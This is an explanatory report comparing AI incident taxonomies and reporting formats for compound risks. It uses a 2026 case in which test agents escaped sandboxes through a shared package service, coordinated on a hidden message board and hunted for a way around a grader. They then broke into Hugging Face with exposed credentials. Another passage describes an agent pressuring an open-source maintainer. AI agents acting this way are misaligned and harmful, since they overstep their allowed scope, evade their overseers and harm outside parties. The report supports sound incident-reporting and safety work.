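# Standard taxonomies and reporting formats for compound AI risks

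## What compound AI risks are, and an example from July 2026

A compound AI risk is the risk that several conditions, safeguards or AI systems together cause harm that none of them would cause alone. The idea is older than AI. Investigators of air crashes and reactor accidents have long found that one broken part seldom explains a disaster, and climate scientists study floods and fires in much the same way. It is now a practical concern for AI because companies run thousands of agents (programs in which a language model plans a task and carries it out with software tools), often on shared infrastructure.

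Developers, regulators and researchers keep records of what goes wrong with AI systems. They usually call each entry an incident, meaning an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, or crossed a limit set for it. Laws and standards define the word differently, and some add thresholds. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not. Most risk lists and incident forms have room for only one system, one cause and one harm, so they don't suit compound events.

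### The forms of compound risk

Conditions can coincide by chance. Suppose a hospital's triage software underrates one rare illness, the nurse who usually double-checks its ratings is off sick, and an update has hidden an on-screen warning. The hospital could tolerate any one of these for years, but a patient with that illness who arrives when all three are present could be harmed.

In a cascading failure, one failure triggers the next, in the same system or in others. For example, an agent writes a wrong figure into a stock database, a purchasing program places orders based on it, and the supplier's software reschedules a factory. The sequence matters here, unlike with coinciding conditions, because breaking the chain early prevents the failures that would follow.

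Several safeguards that their designers assumed to be independent can also fail for one shared reason, which is called a common-cause failure. If each of two monitors misses 1 dangerous action in 100 and their misses are independent, both will miss the same action once in 10,000. But if a tenth of each monitor's misses have a shared cause, such as a blind spot in the language model that both use, the chance that both miss is 0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)², or about 0.00108. The first term is the chance of a shared miss, and the second is the chance that two separate misses coincide. The total is nearly eleven times the chance under independence, and if all the misses were shared, two monitors would miss as many dangerous actions as one.

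Small effects can add up until they matter. A recruitment tool that slightly marks down applicants from one district may never produce a decision worth reporting. Yet if most employers in a city use it, people from that district stop getting interviews.

Finally, an emergent risk is a compound risk that appears only when systems interact, so nobody can find it by testing each system separately. Two pricing agents might each pass every test their owners set and still raise prices together once they start reacting to each other. This is a particular problem for AI developers because much of their safety testing examines one model at a time.

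Climate research already has a scheme of this kind. *A typology of compound weather and climate events* (Zscheischler et al., 2020) sorts events by how hazards and their drivers combine. In a preconditioned event, an existing condition makes a hazard worse, as when heavy rain falls on soaked ground. A multivariate event involves several drivers or hazards in one place, such as a storm surge that meets a flooding river. Temporally compounding events happen in succession, as when a second storm arrives before roofs damaged by the first are repaired. Spatially compounding events affect connected places at the same time, as when harvests fail in several exporting countries in one year.

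Much of this also applies to AI. None of the ingredients has to be extreme, and because the typology sorts by structure, a flood and a fire can share a type. But unlike droughts and heatwaves, AI agents search for gaps. OpenAI warned in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that agents can join vulnerabilities, credentials and permissions into attack paths that people may miss when they assess each weakness separately. An estimate that treats the ingredients as independent accidents will therefore probably be too low.

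Compound AI risks are distinct from "compound AI systems", the engineering term for systems that combine several components, such as a language model with a search engine and a calculator. Such a system may carry no compound risk worth recording. A compound event can involve a single model without other components, if the people and safeguards around it fail together.

### Taxonomies, reporting formats and safety cases

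A taxonomy is an agreed set of categories with rules for placing a risk or event in them. People can use it to count how many incidents this year involved several agents, for example, and see whether the number is rising. The rules matter as much as the category names, because without them two careful people will file the same event in different categories.

A reporting format specifies a report's fields, permitted values and deadlines. It determines what reporters have to find out, and information that has no field tends to go unrecorded.

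A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It is used mostly before any harm occurs. A reader can examine each claim in it, including the claim that two safeguards are independent.

People have not yet settled on the categories or the fields for AI. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that no standards exist for AI incidents, and that transparency efforts will be unreliable until somebody develops them. They also want reporting to cover a deployment's whole supply chain, because a developer who releases a model for others to run cannot observe what happens to it afterwards.

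If a reporting form has one box each for the system, the cause and the harm, two people investigating the same compound event may enter different causes, such as "software vulnerability" and "misaligned model", and both be right. Anyone who later counts the entries will see either two different kinds of event or one event classified by whoever reported it first.

The form also has no field for how the causes were related, which a reader needs to know to tell which remedy would have worked. If the conditions coincided by chance, removing one of them may be enough. After a common-cause failure, adding another safeguard with the same weakness does not help. The problem is worst for near misses, because an event that met four of the five conditions for a disaster is recorded as four small, unconnected faults.

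The EU AI Act rests on similar assumptions. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) notes that legal scholars already find the Act under strain from agents, because it presumes discrete technical artefacts, static risk profiles and fixed roles for the companies involved. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, wants investigators to gather much more information than a one-cause form records. According to The Decoder, METR's questions cover the models involved, the conditions at the time, the active safeguards, whether different instances of a model colluded, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour.

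### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the public facts come from two reports dated 26 August, one by OpenAI and the other METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). For the METR report, two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. METR took no payment but accepted computing credits that it values at roughly $400,000. OpenAI chose the period under study and could redact non-public material.

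The evaluation was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI wanted to see the models' full ability, so it ran the evaluation without its production classifiers, the filters that normally stop dangerous cyber work, and relied on isolation instead. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, with no direct internet access and no sanctioned way to reach the other agents. But the sandboxes shared one outlet, an internal service called Artifactory from which agents could install software packages.

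The package service had been causing problems for two months. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it didn't have and left a note in the service asking whether any other agent had it. Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the service, and around the same time an internal team noticed some of this activity.

A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the service as a message board and a way through the network, but on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. Late on 4 July, the volume of agent activity brought the service down. OpenAI took it offline the next day, found that agents had gained administrator access, rebuilt it with tighter settings and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. By OpenAI's account, the leaders responsible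 for incident response did not at that point appreciate the message board or its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

OpenAI then launched tens of thousands of agents. Some had tasks that were impossible to solve by permitted means because of an unintended defect in the benchmark. On 8 July agents found a new way to leave messages in the rebuilt service. Over the following days about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board. They assigned work, recruited helpers and worked out conventions for sharing tools without interfering with each other. METR lists several results that a lone agent of similar ability would probably not have reached, often because some agents put their own tasks at risk by running experiments to get information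 for the others.

The agents spent most of this effort on the scoring. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the secret string that counts as proof of a solved task. But they had also read the paper describing ExploitGym, and their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated grader to check their transcripts and reject a string obtained in the wrong way. Hundreds of them spent days looking for a way around this grader. OpenAI had not installed one, so the agents could have passed by submitting the string.

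The search led the agents to Hugging Face, which hosts data from related benchmarks. On 10 July an agent found user credentials for the site that somebody had left exposed online (two working ones by METR's count, fourteen by OpenAI's) and posted them to the board. On 11 July agents got into Hugging Face's production systems, and roughly 700 eventually took part. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon joined in. They acknowledged in their reasoning that the activity was out of scope, but justified joining on the grounds that the attack might help the shared project and that peers had asked.

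The attack was fading before OpenAI knew of it. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. Its investigators later reconstructed about 17,600 actions (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*) and reported that the only customer content the agents had reached was five datasets that appeared to be linked to ExploitGym or a similar benchmark. OpenAI says the agents also downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories.

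Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, described an intrusion that an autonomous agent system had carried out from start to finish. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer concerned about its own data. On 19 July, an alert showed that agents were interfering with OpenAI's internal infrastructure. This activity was not part of the chain that led to Hugging Face, but staff who followed up the alert found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files on 20 July. The two companies compared notes and found that the credentials matched. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July. It also notified the EU authorities, while Californian officials said that the breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

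The accounts differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI's report describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online, and Hugging Face's investigators also thought the intruder was looking for reference solutions. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Many had already decided that their task was impossible, so a stolen solution would have been of little use.

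METR had better evidence for this than an outsider could get, because it had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' step-by-step reasoning, as well as the contents of the board. That was too much to read by hand, so METR left a large part of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The model made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and around 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on it. The investigators say they cannot rule out that it misled them. METR's reading is probably right, but a careful reporter would record it as an inference.

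### Which conditions combined

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that persist for a long time, and messages that drew other agents off their goals. These factors all concern the models and their tasks. The two reports support a longer list that also includes the safeguards and the people running them.

| Condition | Established | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
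| Unsolvable tasks | No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from that group | That these tasks drove agents to look for other routes |
| Persistence and large budgets | Participation in the board varied with reasoning effort and could rise the longer agents worked | That training for persistence and teamwork made the main model readier to take part |
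| A shared package service | Agents used it to message each other and to reach the internet | That proper separation at this one point would have stopped both |
| Safeguards switched off | OpenAI ran the evaluation without its production filters, prompts and review systems | That those safeguards would have caught or prevented the attack |
| Habits from training | OpenAI's later review found that serious unauthorised messaging rose during one training run | That this made the July message board likelier |
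| A mistaken belief about scoring | The agents' reasoning refers repeatedly to a transcript check that OpenAI had not installed | That this belief was the main reason for going after Hugging Face |
| Warnings without a full response | Responders handled alerts on 27 June and 5 July, and evaluations resumed on 7 July | That a stronger response would have averted the breach |
| Weaknesses outside OpenAI | Users had exposed credentials, and Hugging Face's systems had flaws | That the attack would have stalled without them |

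The entries on training and safeguards rely on OpenAI's own account, because its agreement with METR did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards were effective, or how well OpenAI had investigated. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies an internal research model as the main driver, and METR's transcripts support this. OpenAI has restricted access to the model, so outsiders cannot test it, and METR's team could not query it either.

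The isolation failure was necessary for the July breach, since none of the other factors would have mattered behind a sound sandbox, but it was not sufficient. In May, agents had already reached the internet from OpenAI's research environment and had even used exposed credentials to set up small projects on Hugging Face. OpenAI has found no connection between that episode and the July intrusion. Unsolvable tasks and the first message board also appeared in May, but none of these factors produced anything like the July breach at the time.

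This evidence is only suggestive, because the models and the scale of the runs also differed. OpenAI has come closest to testing what happens when one contributing factor is removed. When it tested the models on ExploitGym with the prompt and surrounding software from its commercial products, their tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some tests. If that result holds up, the bare test set-up contributed more than the word "confluence" implies.

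The breach took nearly every form that compound risks can take. It was a common-cause failure, because two seemingly separate safeguards, separation between agents and separation from the internet, both failed at the same package service. OpenAI has since called for overlapping, independent controls. The breach also cascaded from internet access to exposed credentials to Hugging Face's servers, and every success posted to the board brought in more agents. The board was emergent, because testing one agent alone in one sandbox could not have revealed what several hundred would do with a shared noticeboard. Small signs had also appeared in the weeks before (a stray note, a forbidden web request, a network scan, an outage), but nobody considered them together.

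The combination may not have been as rare as OpenAI says. Several researchers told METR's team that the models had tended to improvise message boards since at least May, and other companies' agents have done the same. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company had admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has tested that allegation, as IBTimes UK points out, and the figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. But if the individual elements are common, even an unlikely combination of them will happen again once developers run enough agents.

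OpenAI's report also acknowledges that agents can behave in ways that don't fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising such behaviour may take specialists from several teams. On 27 June the company's responders could see the message board, but they had been called to look at a network scan.

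## The view that all AI incidents should go into one common record

OpenAI, METR and Hugging Face each published an account of the July breach, and each organised the facts differently. Readers can piece the accounts together for one famous event, but nobody will do that for thousands of smaller ones. Some researchers and officials therefore want everyone who reports an AI incident, whether developer, user or regulator, to fill in the same short set of core fields.

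One reason for a common record is that it would let people compare reports. In *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) examined two public collections as of September 2024. The AI Incident Database (AIID) held 759 incidents, and the AIAAIC repository held 1,009. AIID had no field for the application's name or the sector affected, while AIAAIC had none for the people harmed. The two also differed on what to count. AIAAIC included smog from gas turbines at an xAI data centre, which Agarwal and Nene do not consider an AI incident because no AI application produced the smog. Because the collections differ in these ways, an analyst cannot add up their entries or tell whether a type of failure is becoming more common.

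A common format would also help warnings reach everyone concerned. An attack that works on one language model often works on others, so a researcher who finds one may want to alert a dozen organisations, and filling in all their forms can take a day or more. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 reporting systems and found that their forms had between 7 and 53 fields. It also found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, even when those competitors' models may share the flaw. If the researcher gives up after the first form, the other companies' users remain exposed to the attack.

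A common record could also reveal patterns that no single organisation can see. For example, agents at more than one company have improvised message boards. A developer that sees only its own logs may take this for a quirk of one training run, but an analyst with everybody's reports could recognise that it is common. Aviation offers some evidence that pooling works. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a study which estimated that 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft were reported to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of all reports and added details to another 7 per cent that the FAA already had from elsewhere.

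### The OECD's common reporting framework

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, published a core format for reporting AI incidents in February 2025. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) argue that countries should agree on a common format before they build their own reporting schemes, because aligning the schemes afterwards would be costly.

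"Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents", an OECD paper, proposes 29 reporting fields, seven of them mandatory. It started with 88 candidate fields from four sources: an OECD scheme for classifying AI systems, the AI Incident Database (AIID), an OECD portal on product recalls, and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which gathers incidents from the news. It kept the ten fields that appeared in at least three sources and added 19 that were considered essential.

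| Group | Mandatory fields | Optional fields |
|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata | Title; description; how the AI system relates to the incident; submitter; supporting material | Date of first known occurrence; country; name and version of the system; organisation that developed or deployed it |
| Harm details | Severity; type of harm | Amount of harm; use in an unintended or wrongful way |
| People and planet | None | Who was affected; effects on human rights; which OECD AI principles are at stake |
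| Economic context | None | Industry; business function; link to critical infrastructure; breadth of deployment |
| Data and input | None | Link to training data |
| AI model | None | Link to the model; usage rights; link to the interaction of multiple AI systems |
| Task and output | None | Task; maximum level of autonomy |
| Other | None | Action taken; steps to reproduce the incident; additional information |

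Reporters write the title and description in their own words and can attach supporting files or links. They give their role and their relation to the incident under "submitter", so readers can tell whether a report comes from the developer, a user, an affected person or a government. Severity has five grades: hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster. The OECD defines a hazard as an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident, so reporters can also submit near misses. The types of harm are physical, psychological, reputational, economic, environmental, harm to the public interest or critical infrastructure, and harm to human rights.

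The field on how the system relates to the incident is the closest thing in the framework to a record of causes. Reporters may select any of six answers:

- direct cause
- contributing factor
- failure to act, as when a fraud detector misses suspicious transactions
- overreliance or intentional misuse
- human error by a developer, operator or user
- failure to comply with the law

Most optional fields offer a list of answers. For instance, the answers for breadth of deployment range from a pilot project to use across several sectors or countries, and those for autonomy range from systems that only support a person to systems that act without one. Five fields are checkboxes with space for a short explanation. They cover wrongful use, human rights, training data, the model, and the interaction of multiple AI systems.

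A valid report can therefore leave out the date, the system and the company. This makes sense for members of the public, who may not know which model is behind a shop's chatbot. But two people could file valid reports on the same event with no details that software could use to match them.

Perset and colleagues planned to add the framework to the AI Incidents Monitor and let anyone submit reports there. According to Longpre and colleagues, some governments, including the Dutch, already use it to share information internally.

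### FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI is an online form that can send one report to many recipients. Researchers at MIT, Northeastern University, Harvard and Hugging Face led the work, with contributors from Stanford, Princeton, Google, the organisation behind AIID, and CERT, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to software vulnerabilities. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced an open-source demonstration version on 1 July 2026, ten days before OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's production systems.

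The form accepts "flaws", a wider category than incidents. A flaw is any set of conditions or behaviours that allows a violation of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, even if no one has been harmed. The reporter first answers yes or no to whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form stops the normal submission and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. The other two answers determine whether the software treats the report as a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard, and which further questions appear.

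Only six fields are required: an identifier for the reporter, the system, the class of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact, and the time. Contact details are optional. Reporters can fill in up to 30 fields, including steps to reproduce the flaw, affected groups, and separate severity ratings for individuals and for society. Academics asked for the two ratings because a chatbot that flatters its users may do little harm to each user but a lot of harm across a whole population.

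The software saves the report in JSON-LD, a file format that labels every item in a way other organisations' programs can interpret. Longpre and colleagues print a sample report that describes extracting the final layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, through the company's public interface, but its system field lists only GPT-3.5-Turbo. A human reader might notice the mismatch, but software that counts or routes reports by system would treat this one as a report about GPT-3.5-Turbo.

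By default the service stores nothing. The reporter downloads the file and can then choose where to send it from dozens of developers, security agencies, coordinators and databases. The tool preselects the likely recipients and can convert the report into formats that recipients such as CERT already use. The demonstration version mostly just lists the intended recipients. Zhu and colleagues say the tool delivers reports only to "a few organizations" that have agreed to receive them, which they do not name. The tool does not prepare submissions for regulators such as the EU AI Office.

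FLARE-AI does not store reports, which protects reporters and gives attackers no central collection of unrepaired flaws to steal. However, its operators therefore cannot search for patterns across developers. Only the recipients can do that, each using just the reports it received.

The evidence that the form works is still limited. Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Security researchers used early prototypes to report real flaws they had previously found, and their complaints led to clearer terms, an "unknown" option for the system, and a description box for each uploaded file. The team did not measure whether people report more flaws with the form or whether recipients fix them sooner, and leaves both questions to future research. They also acknowledge that most of the organisations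 they consulted were North American or European.

### The MIT AI Risk Repository as a shared vocabulary

Even a well-designed form is of limited use if reporters mean different things by the same words. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a database of 1,725 risks extracted from 74 existing taxonomies and frameworks. The first version, from August 2024, had about 770 risks from 43 frameworks, and the team has added more in three updates since.

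Slattery and colleagues sort the risks in two ways. The causal taxonomy covers whether a human or an AI causes the risk, whether the cause is intentional, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment. The domain taxonomy sorts risks by the kind of problem, such as discrimination, privacy violations, misinformation or weapons development, into seven domains and 24 subdomains. If two companies use different names for the same risk, both can point to the same subdomain. The repository catalogues possible risks and is not a reporting format, although researchers have also used its categories to count incidents.

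The causal taxonomy is simple enough for almost anyone to use, but compound events fit it badly. Someone classifying the July breach could defend two different answers to each of the taxonomy's three questions. AI agents attacked Hugging Face, but people had switched off the filters and misjudged the alerts. The agents acted on purpose, though nobody at OpenAI intended an attack. OpenAI was still testing the agents, but the servers they broke into were in everyday use.

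Some of the frameworks underlying the MIT AI Risk Repository contain more of the structure needed to describe compound risks. The *Repository Update* (2025) added one by Chin that describes catastrophic risks by seven attributes, including linearity and order, and another by Anwar and colleagues that covers safety failures among multiple agents. The repository therefore includes risks that arise between systems. But classifying Chin's risks only by entity, intention and timing loses the information about how one step leads to the next.

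### A schema for critical digital infrastructure

Agarwal and Nene designed their own format to fill the gaps they had found in AIID and AIAAIC. It has 30 fields, including four private ones for submission details such as the submitter's name. They added fields that neither database had at the time, including the incident's severity and causes, the application's version, and harm to property, mental health and human rights.

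A taxonomy for telecoms, energy and similar networks accompanies this general schema. A reporter can record a network disruption or a security breach, specify whether it affected the core network, a cloud service or connected sensors, and rate its severity from low to critical. The taxonomy lists four causes of failure: AI misconfiguration, predictive maintenance error, security vulnerability and human error. None of them covers a failure caused by the interaction between two systems that each worked as intended.

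Agarwal works at India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre, a government body that has since issued a standard on the same subject. The Gazette of India (2026) published the official notice in April. In June, India proposed revisions to a draft schema for broadband cable networks at the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency (ITU, 2026). The Centre hopes to extend its standard to other sectors, according to Digital Watch's *India unveils AI incident reporting guidelines for critical infrastructure*.

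### Several systems, several causes and linked reports

A record of a compound event needs to list more than one system and more than one cause, and to link reports that different people filed at different times. The four schemes differ in how well they support this.

| Scheme | Several systems | Several causes | Links between reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD framework | Yes, as free text, with an optional checkbox for interaction | Partly: reporters can select several kinds of AI involvement | No field |
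| FLARE-AI | Yes, as a list | Partly, in optional fields on responsible factors | Each report has an identifier, but Longpre and colleagues describe no field for citing another report |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Only as a type of risk | Poorly, since its three causal questions suit a single cause | Does not apply, because the entries are risks and not events |
| Agarwal and Nene | Yes, for application names | Yes, including contributing factors | No field |

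The two middle columns look better than they are, because a list of five models could mean either that the same flaw exists separately in each or that the models acted together. Researchers who tried FLARE-AI had a similar problem. They were unsure whether to select every affected model or somehow indicate that the flaw was widespread.

Lists of causes are similarly ambiguous. An OpenAI employee filling in the OECD form could have described the July agents as a direct cause, selected human error for the poor monitoring, and mentioned the message board beside the checkbox for interacting systems. A reader would then know most of the contributing factors, but the form has no place to record that two safeguards failed at the same package service.

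The lack of links between reports is even more serious. The stray note of 12 May, the alert of 27 June and the outage of 4 July would have produced three reports, perhaps all graded as hazards. Neither the OECD framework nor Agarwal and Nene's schema has a field for connecting them later.

The breach also shows that distributing reports may matter less than supporters of a common record suggest. News of the intrusion reached OpenAI within a day without a shared form, but the companies realised they were dealing with the same event only after comparing the stolen credentials. A routing tool would have been hard to use because Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it and so could not have named the system. The report could have gone to every large developer, but they would still have needed some detail to match against their own logs.

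### Whether a broad core is too thin

Critics of a common record can object that a format broad enough to cover every incident would capture little detail about each one. A biased recruitment tool, a failed power grid and 1,200 collaborating agents have few features in common, so a set of shared fields that suits all of them will consist mainly of a title, a description and the kind of harm. The OECD's mandatory fields are close to this. Agarwal and Nene want a unified schema, but they similarly complain that general taxonomies miss the details that matter in essential sectors.

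Different users also need different information. A hospital's safety team may want to know how a mistake happened, while a regulator may want to know who was responsible. Wei and Heim studied nine US industries with established reporting systems, including aviation, nuclear power and medicines, and concluded that a single system rarely serves both learning and accountability well. People are less willing to report their own mistakes to an agency that might fine them. Several of the industries divide reporting by who has the information. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for groups such as pilots, flight attendants and technicians, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has separate systems for power plants, fuel facilities and research reactors.

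Supporters can reply that everyone would complete the same small core of fields, and that a hospital, a telecoms company or an AI laboratory could then add its own module. MedWatch, the US system for reporting problems with medicines, works roughly this way, with several forms for different reporters within one main system. The OECD framework also allows for additions. Perset and colleagues expect some authorities to make more fields mandatory, and they suggest further guidelines for reporters with privileged access, who can say more about causes and remedies. In FLARE-AI, the first answers already determine which later questions appear.

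This reply answers most of the objection, and it is a good reason to keep the core short. Longpre and colleagues concede that some recipients will still need more information than one form can reasonably collect, but a follow-up email can often get the rest.

Compound events are harder to handle, because a module only helps if the reporter knows to open it. Anyone at OpenAI who found a stray note in the package service in May would have had little reason to pick a form for multi-agent failures. The core therefore has to include a way to link reports, so that even the most trivial report has it. Every report needs a permanent identifier, and other people must be able to add connections to it after the original reporter has stopped working on it.

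## The view that different kinds of event need different formats

Some people who deal with cyberattacks would rather match the form to the kind of event than start every report from a common record, even one with added modules. Each community would have a form designed for its own investigations. Translation tables would connect the results by mapping the categories or fields of one scheme to those of another.

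An article on the OECD's AI website, *When it comes to AI incidents*, uses two failures of a facial recognition camera to illustrate the problem. In one, the camera mistakes people with certain features for something non-human. In the other, people alter their features so that a home security camera doesn't detect them. Anyone investigating the disguise has to find out how easily others could copy it, how many people already know about it, how common the camera is, and whether other products contain the same components, none of which the OECD framework covers.

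Security teams need these details partly to decide whom to tell. A public warning does little harm if attackers already know about the weakness, but if hardly anyone does, it may help attackers more than users until someone fixes the system. A person reporting that a recruitment tool discriminates rarely faces this choice.

Forms designed for security incidents suit other events just as badly. The article warns that demands for detailed attack documentation can obscure the essential facts of a human rights or robotics case. It compares such cases to a lettuce leaf that kills someone although nobody attacked the food supply.

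The article offers two remedies. The OECD could add security fields that appear only when a reporter needs them, or security incidents could have their own process, with a flag in the common record and a clear way to pass cases between the two processes. The article leans towards the extra fields, which would amount to a module on a common core. But it accepts that the two communities may end up working separately, and it says their differences reflect real needs.

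### A form for attacks on AI systems

In *Position*, Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues (2024) drafted a form for reporting security incidents alone. They asked twelve industry experts in AI security, governance and adversarial testing what they would want in a report, then compared the answers with existing databases and with model cards, the summaries that developers publish about their models. Four of the authors refined the draft, and three used it to label incidents from existing databases and corrected the flaws they found. The original experts and some new ones then commented on the revised draft.

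The form covers events that affect, or could affect, an AI system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. In other words, somebody may have read what they shouldn't, altered something, or put the system out of use. The event must also lead to harm to health, infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment, although the authors intend the definition to include weaknesses found in testing. The draft has 26 questions, by their count, in four main parts:

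- **Metadata:** an identifier, the reporter, the reporter's organisation and the date.
- **The system attacked:** the model and its version, its intended use, and the origin of its data, code and weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model behaves).
- **The attack:** the root cause, the attacker's intent, the type of attack, the part of the system attacked, the access the attacker had, and the defences already in place.
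- **The consequences:** any breach of regulations, the harm, the security property affected, and whether the same attack could work on other AI systems.

A final part has space for comments and for links to related incidents in the same collection or another. The OECD framework has no field for such links or for the defences that failed.

The form still assumes one model and one root cause. Bieringer and colleagues acknowledge that it does not handle systems with several models, and suggest answering the questions about the system once for each model. That would list the models without describing how they affected each other. The form also excludes attacks carried out with AI, so it would not cover the agents' break-in at Hugging Face, probably the best-known AI security event of 2026.

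Bieringer and colleagues present the draft as a wish list and invite others to propose a shorter minimum. They do not settle how much companies could share about proprietary models, but suggest a trusted third party as one solution. They have evidence of what experts would like to know, but not of whether a busy security team could supply it.

### Control incidents and near misses

Some events with serious security consequences have no attacker. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents a cybersecurity challenge. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that agents took unauthorised actions in the real world in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. The institute had allowed internet access and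 switched off some safeguards, so the figures are weak evidence of how ordinary products behave. Questions about an attacker's intent and access would have been useless for reporting these actions.

Three US agencies have since defined a category for such events in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published on 16 October 2026. They are NIST, the federal standards institute; the NSA, the signals intelligence agency; and CISA, which is responsible for civilian cybersecurity. The agencies write "super intelligence" because a presidential order of 29 September told them to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence". According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*, the order applies it to the same technologies that federal law calls AI, so the definitions do not assume a machine smarter than people.

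A control incident, in the agencies' definition, has four elements:

1. One or more agents take action.
2. The action is significant.
3. The action is uninstructed, meaning that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take it.
4. The action compromises a policy, control or security measure that the operator imposed to limit the task or to keep humans in oversight.

The definition includes implicit policies, so the operator need not have written the limit down. It also covers actions that affect no one outside the company. The action can take place during development, testing or use, although the agencies wrote the document mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents.

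A near miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

These definitions would have changed how OpenAI classified the events before the Hugging Face breach. By 26 May its agents had reached the internet through the package service, which broke a limit on their environment without affecting Hugging Face's production systems. If OpenAI had judged this significant, it would have recorded a control incident more than six weeks before the attack. The stray note of 12 May is harder to classify. It might have been a near miss, but only if somebody could reasonably have foreseen what the notes would lead to.

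What counts as an incident therefore depends largely on how each organisation interprets "significant". The agencies list severity scoring as an area for future work and ask each organisation to set its own criteria and scores. For now, two companies could see the same behaviour and record different numbers of incidents.

The agencies also distinguish a control incident from a cybersecurity incident. An AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. One can cause the other, as when an agent breaks into another company's servers. But a control incident may have nothing to do with computer security. NIST, NSA and CISA give the examples of an agent moving machinery or making a payment without authorisation.

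### The evidence to keep and the people to tell

A control incident calls for different evidence from a discrimination case, where investigators would mostly compare outcomes across groups. A legal summary of the document in the National Law Review lists model weights, intermediate copies saved during training, the environments the agents worked in, sandbox and network logs, and actions and tool calls that the system rejected. The rejected actions and calls show what an agent tried to do but was blocked from doing, which a record of successful actions would leave out.

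Developers should also keep time-stamped logs that are hard to alter and detailed enough to reconstruct each agent's actions and reasoning. The summary adds that humans should verify the key facts, and that models from outside the family that caused the incident should cross-check them. METR's investigation of the July breach fell short of the cross-checking recommendation because it relied on a model that also ran some of the agents.

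On reporting, the summary describes three practices:

- **Affected parties:** Developers should notify every party whose systems the agents compromised or exploited, including those that were only a route to another target, and share timelines and transcripts with its responders.
- **Government:** They should first meet any legal duty to report, then voluntarily send information on control incidents and near misses to centres at NIST and the NSA. These reports should concentrate on the unsanctioned actions and the explanation for them, and not just on which systems the agents compromised.
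- **The public:** They should share information publicly. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that they should do so where appropriate and as early as feasible.

Asking for an explanation is sensible, but it encourages guesses about motive. OpenAI and METR interpreted the motives of the July agents differently, and a form with one box for the explanation would have hidden their disagreement. Eurasia Review proposes that records separate what investigators observed from their hypotheses about the agent's intent. The records would also include the original assignment, the tools available, what the agent did beyond the assignment, and the conditions under which work resumed.

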